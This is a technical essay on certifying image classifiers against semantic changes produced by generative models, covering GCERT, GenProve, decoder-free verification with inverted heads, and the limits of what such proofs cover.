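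A weak decoder can leave out the intended change. Suppose a decoder can't draw glasses, and we certify a face-recognition model on the line from a face without glasses to the same face with them. Every decoded image shows the face without glasses, so the model recognises the person on 100% of the line, but it may still fail on real photographs of the person wearing glasses. Hanspal and Lomuscio warn that verification can wrongly suggest invariance in this way, either because the encoder maps all variations of an attribute to the same latent vector or because the decoder isn't expressive enough. In this example, looking at the decoded second endpoint would reveal that the glasses are missing.

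Unwanted changes are common because attributes occur together in the training data. Many editing methods move a latent vector along a direction associated with one attribute. *AttDiff-GAN* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that these directions are typically not orthogonal (at right angles to each other), so editing one attribute also alters others. The paper describes this problem both for GANs and for diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps.

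Suppose the unit vectors for "old" and "eyeglasses" have an inner product of 0.5. A step of length 1 towards "old" also moves the face 0.5 towards "eyeglasses". Subtracting half of the eyeglasses vector from the step cancels that movement and keeps 0.75 of the movement towards "old". This correction works only if each vector captures a single attribute and means the same thing everywhere in latent space. Huang and colleagues instead train a separate network to make the edits.

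Entanglement also makes failures harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a predicted concept flipped in their tests on generated birds, but their rate includes both real changes in the images and errors by the concept predictor.

### How GCERT looks for independent directions

Yuan, Wang and Su designed GCERT to avoid unintended changes along the line. Their paper, *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, raises three objections to interpolating between two images, as GenProve does. First, the second image may not be available, since few people have matching photographs of the same dog standing up and lying down. Second, a line between two faces at different angles may also change something else, such as gender. Third, the line may overshoot, passing through an image rotated by 90 degrees on the way to a copy rotated by 30 degrees. The first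 objection is weaker against GenProve's moustache test, because Mirman and colleagues made the second endpoint by adding an attribute vector.

GCERT needs only one image. It encodes the image as z and moves along a unit vector s:

x′ = G(z + δs), with δ from 0 to δ_max,

where G is the generator. The result is still a latent segment, so ExactLine and GenProve can both analyse it. GCERT's contribution is in how it chooses s and trains G.

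For a small step Δz, the image changes by approximately J(z)Δz. The Jacobian J(z) is a matrix containing the rate at which each colour value changes with each latent entry. The squared size of the image change is therefore

Δzᵀ JᵀJ Δz,

and the matrix JᵀJ determines which latent directions affect the image and how strongly. Many directions hardly affect it. GCERT separates them by writing JᵀJ as the sum of a low-rank matrix R, which accounts for the visible changes, and a noise matrix. A singular value decomposition (SVD) of R then gives a set of orthogonal unit vectors. If R has rank r, the first r vectors change the image and the others leave it almost unchanged. For a StyleGAN that generates faces of 256 × 256 pixels, Yuan and colleagues found a rank of about 35.

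The vectors that change nothing are useful for local edits. To change only the eyes, GCERT computes one Jacobian for the pixels around the eyes and another for the rest of the picture. It collects the vectors that leave the rest of the picture unchanged as the columns of a matrix B. It then takes a vector v that changes the eyes and projects it:

s = BBᵀv.

Suppose v = (0.8, 0.6, 0) is meant to change the eyes, and only the first latent entry can change without affecting the rest of the picture. Projecting v onto the first axis gives (0.8, 0, 0). The eyes then change less per step, but the hair stays the same.

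Orthogonal vectors don't necessarily correspond to separate attributes, however. Suppose one latent entry darkens the hair and another dims the lighting. Dimmer light darkens the hair as well, so the two entries affect some of the same pixels, and JᵀJ might be

(5, 3)
(3, 5).

The SVD of this matrix gives the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Each direction changes both the hair and the lighting, although separate entries of the original latent vector controlled them. The method finds directions whose effects on the pixels are uncorrelated, but a person may still see two attributes in one direction. The method also doesn't label the directions, so someone has to decode images along each one to find out what it changes.

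The Jacobian also describes the generator only near z. GCERT fixes the direction s at the start of the line, and a direction that only closes the eyes there may also age the face further along. A long line therefore needs its own check.

Yuan and colleagues checked geometric changes on handwritten digits by measuring the smallest rectangle around each digit. For example, moving a digit did not change its angle or size. For faces, they show example images in which changing the mouth appears to leave the other features unchanged.

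### Making the image change steadily

GCERT also requires the image to change in step with the latent vector. For some constant C and every pair of latent vectors z and z′,

‖z − z′‖/C ≤ dist(G(z), G(z′)) ≤ C‖z − z′‖.

The left inequality rules out two latent vectors with the same image, and the right one rules out sudden jumps. The term "dist" is the semantic difference between two images, and Yuan and colleagues give no formula for it.

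To encourage this property, they add a term to the generator's training loss. Each training step draws two latent vectors z₀ and z₁ and a point a fraction λ of the way between them, z_λ = z₀ + λ(z₁ − z₀). The extra loss is

‖G(z_λ) − λG(z₁) − (1 − λ)G(z₀)‖.

(The published formula has the opposite sign in front of the last term. This is presumably a misprint, since at λ = 0 it would pull every image towards zero.)

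At λ = 0.5, this loss pulls the decoded image towards the pixel-wise average of the two endpoint images, the double exposure that causes problems for convex verifiers. If the loss reached zero everywhere, the generator would be an affine function and every line would be a cross-fade. GCERT adds this loss to the generator's original loss, which counteracts the effect by rewarding realistic images. A cross-fade can't show a head turning, so a steady change in the pixels can conflict with a steady change in what the image shows.

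The generator didn't exceed the intended range of change, at least on digits. Yuan and colleagues generated pairs of images that differed by a known rotation, shift, scaling or shear, sampled points on the lines between them and checked whether the decoded digits stayed within that range. All 10,000 checks passed. The test covers only sampled points, and a line that jumped from 5 to 25 degrees of rotation would also pass, because both angles are within a range of 30 degrees.

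### What did GCERT certify?

Yuan and colleagues used ExactLine to find out how far each of 100 test digits could change before a classifier altered its answer. They give the averages for four classifiers:

| Classifier | Rotation | Shift | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fully connected layers | 41.1° | 6.5 pixels | 32% |
| 2 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 52.9° | 7.6 pixels | 39% |
| 4 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 72.3° | 9.1 pixels | 44% |
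| Same, trained on transformed digits | 90.0° | 9.3 pixels | 51% |

The ranking of the classifiers is more reliable than the angles themselves because all four received images from the same generator. A reported angle of 72.3 degrees is accurate only if the generator rotates digits correctly. An average of exactly 90.0 degrees may also reflect the largest angle tested.

For faces, Yuan and colleagues tested a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person. They took 100 pairs of CelebA photographs, edited one photograph in each pair and used GenProve to bound the share of the line on which the decision stayed the same.

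| Edit | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Face orientation | 97.6% | 100% |
| Hair colour | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| Nose size | 90.3% | 95.2% |
| Eyes (open, close or add glasses) | 60.3% | 69.7% |

Changes to the eyes clearly caused the most failures. The figures summarise 100 pairs, so we can't tell from them whether a typical pair failed on a third of its line or a third of the pairs failed on their whole line. If an edit to the eyes also made the face look like someone else's, some of the changed decisions would be correct.

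The bounds for the eyes are 9.4 percentage points apart, partly because Yuan and colleagues count only whole linear pieces and don't compute where the score crosses the threshold within a piece.

The driving test used a network that chooses a steering angle from 256 × 128 pixel dashcam images. CycleGAN, a style-translation model, added rain or fog at an adjustable strength. Yuan and colleagues ran AI2, an incomplete verifier, on 500 images. At a strength of 0.2, it proved that the steering decision stayed the same for 97.5% of images with rain and 96.2% with fog. At 0.5 the figures were 80.3% and 75.2%, and at 0.8 they were 70.9% and 61.7%.

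These are percentages of images with a complete proof, so they aren't comparable with the shares in the face test. If an image has no proof, the steering may really change, or AI2 may have been too imprecise to find a proof. The certificate also doesn't establish that the weather is realistic. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but CycleGAN learns from unpaired photographs of different scenes, and its fog may not thicken with distance.

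### Does the soundness proof cover real images?

Yuan and colleagues argue that their latent segment includes every image of the intended change. They write that if it missed one, two different latent vectors would have to produce the same image, which the left inequality of the continuity condition rules out.

This doesn't follow for real images. Take a decoder with two pixels that turns a position a between 0 and 1 into

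d(a) = (a, 0).

Distances between images equal distances between positions, so the continuity condition holds with C = 1 and no two positions share an image. Suppose the real change passes through the image (0.5, 0.1). The decoder never produces this image, even though the condition holds.

The argument is valid if "every image of the change" means every image of the form G(z + δs), which is how the paper formally defines a mutation. But then the segment includes all of them by definition, and the argument doesn't need continuity. Elsewhere, Yuan and colleagues want a line between an image and a copy rotated by 30 degrees to include all the rotations in between and no others. The proof doesn't establish this claim about real rotations.

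The argument that the line includes no unwanted images has a similar gap. It assumes that an unwanted image would appear through a sudden jump, but unwanted changes can also be gradual. In the decoder

d(a) = (a, a(1 − a)),

the second pixel should stay at 0 but rises smoothly to 0.25 in the middle of the line and falls back again. The continuity condition holds here too, with C = √2. Yuan and colleagues also rely on the independence of their directions, but the Jacobian supports that only near the start of the line.

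They do exclude changes that the generator never saw in training. If the generator saw only closed eyes, GCERT can't certify a face-recognition network against opening them. They suggest fine-tuning the generator on images of the missing change, and in their experience a few dozen are enough. This helps when someone notices that a whole kind of change is missing, but less when the generator has seen plenty of glasses and still produces only the common frames.

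The same question affects GCERT's comparison with DeepG, which bounds the pixels of rotated and shifted images from an explicit formula. On 100 digits rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction, GCERT's upper and lower bounds on a pixel were 0.075 apart on average, and DeepG's were 0.120 apart. For shifts of up to four pixels, the averages were 0.087 and 0.144. The paper describes the improvement as about 60% in one place and about 40% in another. Both are roughly right for rotation, since 0.120 is 60% more than 0.075, and 0.075 is 37.5% less than 0.120.

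However, DeepG bounds every image that the rotation formula produces, while GCERT bounds the images from a generator that learned to imitate rotation. In DeepG's illustration, one pixel's value falls from 0.98 to 0.44 as a digit turns, so any sound bounds on the real rotation must be at least 0.54 apart at that pixel. A generator that blurs the digit or turns it too little could give a narrower range, but only by leaving out real rotated digits.

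One could test this by rotating each digit in small steps and checking whether every pixel stays within GCERT's bounds. Yuan and colleagues avoided pixel-by-pixel comparisons because different resampling rules give slightly different values for the same rotation, but a small tolerance could allow for that. Without such a test, DeepG's certificate for rotation is better supported than GCERT's. GCERT is more useful for changes that have no formula.

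### How far are real images from the line?

For some changes we can obtain the real intermediate images and see where they lie in latent space. Hanspal and Lomuscio did this with objects at known poses, including 3D models that they rendered from different angles. They encoded the two most extreme poses, drew a line between them, and measured how far the encodings of the intermediate poses were from it:

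distance = ‖e(x) − p‖/√m,

where e(x) is the encoding of an intermediate image x, p is its projection onto the line and m is the number of latent dimensions. Dividing by √m makes latent spaces of different sizes comparable. With 64 dimensions, an encoding 2.4 units from the line has a distance of 0.3.

If the three encodings were independent random vectors from a standard Gaussian distribution, the distance in a large latent space would be about √1.5, or 1.22. Hanspal and Lomuscio compared their trained models with an untrained Gaussian baseline like this and found much lower distances for most lines. The distances fell further when they trained the encoder and decoder to invert each other, and when they replaced the straight line with a path guided by a network trained to distinguish real images from fake ones. The closer fit hardly changed the verification results.

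A small distance isn't enough to show a good fit, because an encoder that ignored pose would map every angle to the same latent vector and all the distances would be zero. The measure also doesn't use decoded images, so it needs to be paired with a check that the decoder draws the poses correctly.

The attribute linearity score measures how evenly an attribute changes along a line. Karmali, Parihar and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Semantic Regularization of Latent Spaces in StyleGANs*, apply an attribute classifier to decoded images at evenly spaced positions. If c(t) is the classifier's score at a fraction t of the way along, perfect linearity would mean

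c(t) = c(0) + t(c(1) − c(0)).

The attribute linearity score is the average squared difference between the two sides, so lower is better. For a StyleGAN2 variant trained on faces, the average over six attributes was 1.59, and deviations were largest between t = 0.4 and t = 0.8. Karmali and colleagues reduced the average to 1.32 by aligning the generator's internal features with those of a pretrained vision network. The score for smiling fell from 1.48 to 0.99, but the score for age fell only from 1.18 to 1.15.

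If age changes linearly, a guaranteed bound on a share of the line is also roughly a bound on a share of the ageing. The linearity measure can also reveal unwanted changes. If both endpoints have the same gender score, perfect linearity means that the score stays constant, and any deviation suggests that gender changes along the way and then changes back. Karmali and colleagues warn that the measure doesn't suit attributes such as eyeglasses, which are either present or absent.

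This check can be done without sampling if the generator and classifier are both piecewise linear. In that case c(t) is piecewise linear too, so its largest deviation from the straight line must occur at a breakpoint. ExactLine's list of points would then be enough to prove that the gender score stays within a given band. The proof would still depend on a classifier, preferably a different one from the detector under test.

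A generator as a whole, like a single line, can fail to cover many real images. Karmali and colleagues report recall, which uses features from a pretrained network to estimate the share of real images that fall within the region occupied by generated ones. For StyleGAN2 on a large face dataset, recall was 0.45. Precision, the share of generated images that fall within the region of real ones, was 0.68. Truncation, a common technique that keeps latent vectors close to their average, raised precision to 0.83 but lowered recall to 0.22. Because a generator can produce more convincing faces while covering fewer real ones, convincing samples are weak evidence of coverage. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* suggests checking both the shifts that a generative model captures and the counterexamples that a verifier finds.

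### Can a curved path avoid unrealistic images?

A straight latent line may pass through images unlike any in the training data, even when both endpoints are realistic. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, show StyleGAN2 examples with warped shapes, deformed textures and animals of no clear species near the middle of the line. They instead use a curved path that keeps the perceived change between neighbouring images small.

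They represent the path as a chain of latent points z₀, z₁, …, z_T. With the endpoints fixed, they adjust the other points to minimise a weighted version of

Σ ‖h(G(z_{i+1})) − h(G(z_i))‖²,

where h gives the features that a vision network computes from an image. Squaring the differences favours even steps. Covering a feature distance of 10 in two steps of 5 costs 25 + 25 = 50, while steps of 9 and 1 cost 82. A detour through a strange image also makes the path longer and therefore more expensive.

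The choice of features matters a lot. When Zaher and colleagues used raw pixels, the images in the middle blended unrelated attributes. GCERT may have the same problem, because its extra training loss also compares pixels. Features from an ordinary ResNet-50 gave better paths but still caused fading and sudden changes of class. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial noise gave smooth transitions. The evidence for this comparison is a set of example images.

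Zaher and colleagues use their paths to explain classifiers and do not certify anything. But neighbouring points on a path are joined by a line segment in latent space, so a line verifier could in principle analyse each segment. That would also cover the images between the chosen points, which the optimisation never evaluates. However, a smoother path isn't necessarily more faithful. For a turning head, one would still have to compare the images along the path with photographs of real heads at intermediate angles.

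Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, certify a curved path without generating any images. They work with CLIP, a model that maps images and texts to vectors of length 1 in a shared space and chooses the label whose text vector is most similar to the image's. Two prompts, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane in this space. Yang and colleagues split the image's vector into a part in the plane, of length r, and a remainder z⊥. They then rotate only the part in the plane:

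γ(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥,

where e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane. The rotated vector keeps its length of 1, which a straight line between two such vectors would not. For any two labels, the difference in similarity has the form A cos φ + B sin φ + C, so the angles at which the labels tie have an exact formula. In one example, the label stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the path and then changes to "samosa".

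The path may not match how a real image's vector would move, so Yang and colleagues allow for a misalignment budget δ. They prove that the label also holds for every vector within δ of the path if its lead over each other label exceeds δ times the distance between the two labels' vectors. For example, if the lead is 0.05 and the label vectors are 0.5 apart, the guarantee holds for any δ below 0.1. The user has to choose δ. Yang and colleagues don't estimate how large the real mismatch is, because that would require additional annotation and calibration.

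One study compared paths defined by text or by a reference image with ExactLine, using image sequences that show a gradual change. It measured the share of each certified path on which the label stays the same, and how far this differed from the same share for a reference path fitted to the images. For changes of shape in generated flower images, the average difference was 19.3 percentage points with ExactLine, 8.7 with text and 6.6 with a reference image. For car colours in real photographs, the figures were 32.8, 11.3 and 6.2. The text path did slightly worse than ExactLine in a few cases, such as aircraft backgrounds (14.9 against 13.0).

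These results provide little evidence about latent segments, because ExactLine here interpolated directly between the pixels of two images, without a decoder. The reference path was also a circular arc, which probably favours a method based on arcs. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) instead uses random smoothing along the data manifold (the set of realistic images) to certify larger changes without extending far beyond it.

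### What can we prove about coverage?

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, prove a limited form of coverage for a decoder trained on pairs of images. Each pair consists of an original y and a changed version x, such as the same scene under different lighting. The decoder g takes a latent vector z together with the original, and the learned perturbation set contains all the images g(z, y) for z in a ball of radius ε. They want this set to contain a close approximation of the real changed image:

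‖g(z, y) − x‖² ≤ δ for some z in the ball.

Their model is a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder takes both images and returns a Gaussian distribution over latent vectors. A second network, the prior, takes only the original and returns another Gaussian, whose centre and spread define the ball. Training makes the decoded images accurate and keeps the two distributions close.

The proof starts from D, the decoder's average squared error on latent vectors drawn from the encoder's distribution for this pair. It then uses a ball around the centre of that distribution that contains 80% of its probability. If every point in the ball had a squared error above D/0.8, the average would be above D, so at least one point must have an error of at most D/0.8. For example, if D is 4, some latent vector in the ball gives an image with a squared error of at most 5.

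That ball surrounds the encoder's centre, while the perturbation set uses a ball around the prior's centre. Wong and Kolter use the closeness of the two distributions to bound how far the good point can be from the prior's centre, which gives a sufficient radius ε. As the training loss approaches its theoretical optimum, the guaranteed error δ approaches zero, though they note that real models may be unable to reach this limit.

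The theorem applies to pairs of images that meet the training conditions. It gives no guarantee for new images, so Wong and Kolter measured the error on test data. The error averaged 0.11 for rotated, shifted and skewed digits, 0.005 for small colour photographs with corruptions such as blur and fog, and 0.006 for photographs of scenes under 25 lighting conditions. They set the ball's radius so that the ball would include the encoder's central estimate for every pair in a validation set.

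The theorem also doesn't limit how strange the other images in the set can be. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error that is zero almost everywhere but has a triangular spike of height a and width 2/a². The area under the spike is 1/a, so with a = 100, the average error is at most 0.01 while the largest is 100. They consider unwanted images a lesser problem than missing ones when the set has to represent an attacker's options, but a single strange image can prevent a verifier from proving a property.

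Coverage by a ball also does not imply coverage by a line. The latent vector whose existence the theorem guarantees can be anywhere in the ball, and a latent segment passes through only a tiny part of the ball.

A detector's output can differ between a real image and its approximation, even when the approximation is good. One could rule this out by proving both that every real image is within a pixel distance ρ of some decoded image and that the detector's output doesn't change within distance ρ of any decoded image. If the detector is right on the decoded images, it is then right on the real images too.

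This is difficult with current errors and certificates. For the corrupted colour photographs, an average squared error of 0.005 over 3,072 colour values corresponds to a Euclidean distance of √(0.005 × 3,072), or about 3.9. Noise certificates for such images usually cover distances of about 1 or less. The average squared error would have to fall about fifteenfold to bring the distance down to 1, and some of the real images would still lie outside that radius because their errors are above average.

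## Can the proof leave the decoder out?

A verifier can leave the decoder out by working with the classifier's own intermediate activations instead of generated images. Hanspal and Lomuscio proposed this in 2023 to make verification less computationally demanding and less dependent on the quality of generated images. Their proofs take a few seconds at most, even for deep classifiers. But they don't cover the decoded images that GenProve analyses, so the two kinds of certificate can give different results for the same pair of photographs.

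### From features to a latent line and back

The method splits the classifier in two. The early layers, F, turn a photograph x into a feature vector, and the last layers, T, turn that vector into a class, so the classifier's output is T(F(x)). Hanspal and Lomuscio add an encoding head, h, that turns the feature vector into a latent vector of the same length. F and h together serve as the encoder of a VAE, whose decoder, d, learns to reconstruct the photograph from the latent vector.

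| Part | Input | Output | Role in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers F | Photograph | Features | Run on the two endpoints only |
| Encoding head h | Features | Latent vector | Run on the two endpoints only |
| Inverted head h⁻¹ | Latent vector | Features | Analysed |
| Last layers T | Features | Class | Analysed |
| Decoder d | Latent vector | Image | None |

For a face x1 and its mirror image x2, the latent segment runs from h(F(x1)) to h(F(x2)). The verifier must prove that T(h⁻¹(z)) gives the same class for every z on this segment. At the first endpoint, h⁻¹ returns exactly F(x1), so the last layers receive the features of the real photograph. A verifier that keeps the decoder would start from a reconstruction of the photograph.

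A VAE normally draws its latent vector at random from a distribution whose mean and spread the encoder outputs. A random draw has no inverse, so Hanspal and Lomuscio define the line using the mean and spread instead.

The head has to be invertible because the proof must recover the features from the latent vector. If a head added two features, (3, 1) and (1, 3) would both become 4, but last layers that compare the two features would give them opposite classes. We then couldn't determine a photograph's class from the fact that it encodes to 4. With an invertible head, any photograph x that encodes to a point z on the line must have the features h⁻¹(z), and therefore the class that the verifier computed for z.

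The classifier's early layers don't have to be invertible, because if they give a face the same features with and without glasses, the classifier treats the two photographs alike. With a separate encoder and decoder, the same loss of information could hide a failure.

An invertible head can't change the length of the vector, so where we split the classifier determines the size of the latent space. Splitting earlier usually gives more latent dimensions and leaves more layers to verify. If we split later, the features may have lost details the decoder needs to reconstruct a face.

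A single-layer head was enough in these experiments. Hanspal and Lomuscio check the singular values of its weight matrix, because a value close to zero means the layer nearly flattens some direction, so inverting it would greatly magnify small errors. They also tried a type of layer that is invertible by construction, but it was harder to train.

### Results for 100 turned heads

The main comparison used a gender classifier with about 6,000 ReLUs and 100 head-flip queries on 64 × 64-pixel CelebA photographs. Every pipeline used the same verifier, VeriNet, which is based on linear programming. The times are averages over the queries it proved safe.

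| Analysed path | Activations | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny decoder and classifier | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| Deeper decoder and classifier | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| ResNet-18 decoder and classifier | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | – |
| Inverted head, 32 dimensions | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Inverted head, 64 dimensions | 192 | 94 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 s |
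| Inverted head, 192 dimensions | 576 | 88 | 12 | 0 | 1.1 s |
| Inverted head, 392 dimensions | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |

(The count of 5,000 is presumably a slip, since the classifier alone has more.)

VeriNet proved nothing with the ResNet-18 decoder, although it ran for about 800 seconds on each undecided query. Smaller decoders made proofs possible, but the tiny one generated much worse faces. Its FID, which measures how far generated images as a group are from real ones (lower is better), was 219, compared with 90 for the ResNet-18 decoder. The pipelines with an inverted head had FIDs from 102 to 114.

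Larger images made little difference to the new method. For 128 × 128 pixel photographs and a classifier with 72,000 ReLUs, it proved 95 or 96 of 100 queries in 0.4 to 1.9 seconds each, while the ResNet-18 decoder again gave no proofs. With ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 classifiers for faces, traffic signs and rendered 3D objects, the method proved 92 to 96 of 100 queries. The early layers can have any depth or structure because the verifier never analyses them.

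The failures with a decoder came from VeriNet, a general-purpose verifier. The comparison did not include ExactLine or GenProve, which are designed for inputs that lie on a line.

It is also unclear whether VeriNet received a line. The paper describes a path between two encodings, but its formula lets the coefficient a take a different value in each latent dimension. Between the encodings (0, 0) and (1, 1), this would give the whole unit square, including (0, 1), instead of the diagonal. The paper also says that the verifier's input has as many dimensions as the latent space, which fits a box better than a line. A proof for the box would cover the line, but a counterexample could lie off the line, and a deep decoder would be much harder to verify over a 32-dimensional box than over a line.

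### The circularity objection

The test depends partly on the network being tested, because the network's early layers determine the features and therefore where the line runs. Hanspal and Lomuscio raise this concern. They reply that we can think of the early layers and the head as an independent encoder, and of the inverted head as a less compute-intensive substitute for decoding an image and running the early layers on it. Seen this way, they argue, their method is identical to the usual one with a decoder.

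This reply is correct under a condition that we can write down. The substitute gives the same features as the longer route if

F(d(z)) = h⁻¹(z) for every z in the latent set.

Applying h to both sides gives h(F(d(z))) = z, so decoding a latent vector and encoding the result must return the same vector. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) verifies small latent regions with interval bounds. It first illustrates its method by assuming that the generator inverts its encoder, but describes this assumption as less realistic.

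The two routes give different verdicts in practice. Every pipeline for a given classifier ran the same queries. VeriNet found 42 of them unsafe with the ResNet-18 decoder, while all but one query was proved safe with the shortest inverted head. At least 41 queries therefore have a counterexample in one pipeline and a proof in the other. Both verdicts can be correct because the pipelines check different sets.

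The success rates of 0% and 99% are therefore for different properties, so they don't show how well the two methods compare. This is clearest for the tiny decoder, where VeriNet decided all 100 queries, so imprecision or a lack of time can't explain the gap between its 61 proofs and the inverted head's 99.

A gradient-based attack, which needs no verifier, supports the same conclusion. It lowered the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 64–69% in the pipelines with a decoder, but only to 87–91% in those with an inverted head. Hanspal and Lomuscio note that their proved accuracy is close to the accuracy under attack. This is good evidence that the verifier is precise, but the attack searched the same shortened path, so it couldn't reveal a mismatch between that path and real faces.

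Results also differ between the inverted heads. Twelve queries were unsafe with 192 dimensions and one with 32, so moving the split to an earlier layer changed the verdict on at least 11 queries. Someone could therefore get a high success rate by choosing where to split.

A late split can make the test too easy. If the inverted head and the last layers were both affine, the latent vectors of each gender would lie on one side of a flat boundary. A line between two correctly classified endpoints would never cross it, and the proof would always succeed, however the classifier handled real faces at intermediate angles. The shortest path has a single activation layer, so it is fairly close to this case, at least if the input really was a line.

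The verifier runs the early layers on only the two endpoint photographs. Suppose they give the features (2, 0) for a face turned left and (0, 2) for the same face turned right, and the classifier is correct when the features add up to more than 1. The features add up to 2 everywhere on the line between these points, so the proof succeeds. If a real photograph of the face looking straight ahead gives (0.3, 0.3), the classifier gets it wrong, but those features aren't on the line, so the verifier never checks them. A good decoder would generate a frontal face, and running the early layers on it would expose the mistake.

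A bad decoder could cause the opposite problem, for example by drawing a blurred frontal face with the features (0.3, 0.3) when a sharp photograph would have given (1, 1). The 41 conflicting verdicts could therefore be missed errors in the classifier, flaws in the decoder, or some of each. Photographs of the same people at intermediate angles would help to distinguish classifier errors from decoder flaws.

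### Counterexamples that vanish when decoded

When VeriNet finds a misclassified latent vector z*, the decoder turns it into an image for people to inspect. The classifier may well classify that image correctly, because the features of d(z*) aren't exactly h⁻¹(z*). Hanspal and Lomuscio call a counterexample spurious when this happens. On CelebA, only 34% of counterexamples were still misclassified after decoding, compared with 70% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 85% on traffic signs.

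They repair a spurious counterexample by running a gradient search from z* for a nearby vector whose decoded image the classifier gets wrong. This raised the three rates to 100%, 96% and 92%. On CelebA, the repair took a median of 2.75 steps, while a full search without the verifier's help took 174. The verifier is evidently good at locating weak spots, even when its own counterexample is spurious.

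The 34% rate comes from few cases, since the four inverted heads in the table found only 28 unsafe queries in total. A repaired counterexample may also lie slightly off the original line. It is then a real error on a generated image but doesn't disprove the stated property.

The mismatch that makes counterexamples disappear can also hide errors on lines that VeriNet proved safe. One could check for such errors by decoding points from the 99 proved queries and running the complete classifier on the images. If it misclassified many of them, we could infer little from the proofs about the images the decoder produces.

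### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to any photograph whose encoding falls inside the verified set, even if the decoder could not produce that photograph, which is an advantage over a proof about generated images. But a line has no thickness, so probably no photographs except those at the two endpoints encode to points exactly on it. Hanspal and Lomuscio's distance measurements show that intermediate poses encode near the line, so covering them would require a thicker set.

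Thicker sets were much harder to verify. When they allowed every latent entry to vary by up to ε around one photograph's encoding, the largest ε they could verify with 32 dimensions was 0.01, and the proof succeeded for fewer than 10% of queries. They had more success varying one entry at a time. When they had trained that entry to represent a labelled change, such as a rotation, they could prove many inputs safe over almost the entry's whole range.

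The certificate doesn't show whether the decoder works. If we replaced the trained decoder with one that always returned a grey square, every proof would still be valid. For the larger classifier, the average error per pixel was 0.23 with 64 latent dimensions and 0.04 with 392, on a scale from −1 to 1, but the number of proofs was almost the same (95 and 96). The decoder still affects the result indirectly, because training it shapes the encoding head.

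The method therefore can't replace GenProve for comparing generators or checking whether a moustache edit also adds a beard. Those questions are about the generated images, so the verifier has to analyse the network that produces them. To test their runway generator, Katz and colleagues found the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce, which is an optimisation problem that a verifier can solve.

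### Verifiers that keep the decoder

Efficiency was a large part of the case for removing the decoder. In an interview about the method, SAIL Group's *SAIL (formerly VAS) Group has a paper on verification against LVM-based specifications* (2023), Hanspal says its main contribution is handling more expressive changes efficiently. Since then, verifiers that combine linear bounds with branch-and-bound have become much better at analysing a generator and a classifier together.

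Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for three benchmarks of this kind. All three keep the generator in the path:

| Networks analysed together | Queries | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Road-scene generator and distance estimator | 21 | Two tools solved 20 |
| Generator of sheared digits and digit classifier | 72 | Six tools solved all |
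| Runway generator and taxiing controller | 60 | Nine tools solved all |

A tool solves a query by finding either a proof or a counterexample. The two best tools on road scenes, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, each found 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. SobolBox solved 19 of the same queries but answered two incorrectly, and the penalties left it with a negative score.

These queries are easier than the head flips in some ways. The road scenes have 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels, but the generator has only five inputs, and each query restricts them to small ranges. A line from a face to its mirror image crosses a much larger part of latent space. We therefore can't infer from the competition whether a current verifier could handle the ResNet-18 decoder that VeriNet failed on. Running the same 100 queries with a current verifier would answer this.

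*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) also keeps the decoder in the proof. It joins a VAE decoder with 8 latent dimensions to networks that steer a simulated car from greyscale images of 80 × 64 pixels. A typical property is that the car steers right for every latent vector in a region taken from right turns. α,β-CROWN proved all ten properties for clean images, each in less than a second. For decoders trained on images with changed brightness or motion blur, 45 of 50 properties held, and no proof took more than two seconds.

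Adding the decoder even made verification faster here. When Parameshwaran and Wang verified the controllers directly on ranges of pixel values, each property took 3 to 5 seconds, compared with about half a second through the decoder. They attribute the speedup to the decoder's smaller input, which has 8 numbers instead of 5,120. The two approaches cover different sets of images, so this is again only a rough comparison, but it shows that a decoder isn't always a bottleneck.

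None of these projects uses an inverted head, and Hanspal and Lomuscio's approach doesn't seem to have become common. A text benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a related shortcut. It starts with sentences that a classifier should recognise, such as questions about whether a chatbot is human, and adds reworded versions. A large language model turns each version into a vector, and the verifier checks a small classifier on the smallest box that contains all the vectors. The proof doesn't cover the language model, just as it doesn't cover the early layers in Hanspal and Lomuscio's method, and a new rewording could produce a vector outside the box.

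A proof that includes the decoder also needs assumptions about real images. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the controller gives nearly the same steering command for a photograph and its reconstruction, aiming for a difference of about 1%. One can measure this difference on any photograph in the dataset, but the proof also covers latent vectors between the encoded photographs, which have no original image to compare with.

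## What happens with wider latent sets, smooth activations and larger generators?

A latent segment covers only one sequence of images. To certify a detector for every combination of how far a face turns and how much the light dims, a verifier needs a region with at least two dimensions. Wider sets also better represent real photographs, whose encodings lie near a line but rarely on it. But the difficulty of a proof can grow very quickly with each added dimension.

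### Why a line is the easy case

On a line, each neuron in the first layer switches on or off at no more than one point. In a two-dimensional region it switches along a straight line, and these lines cross each other. The first line cuts the region into two parts, the second can cut both of them, and the third can cut three parts. N neurons therefore give at most

1 + (1 + 2 + … + N) = 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2

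pieces. In d dimensions the limit is the sum of the binomial coefficients "N choose i" for i from 0 to d. Each piece is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, on which the layer acts as one affine function.

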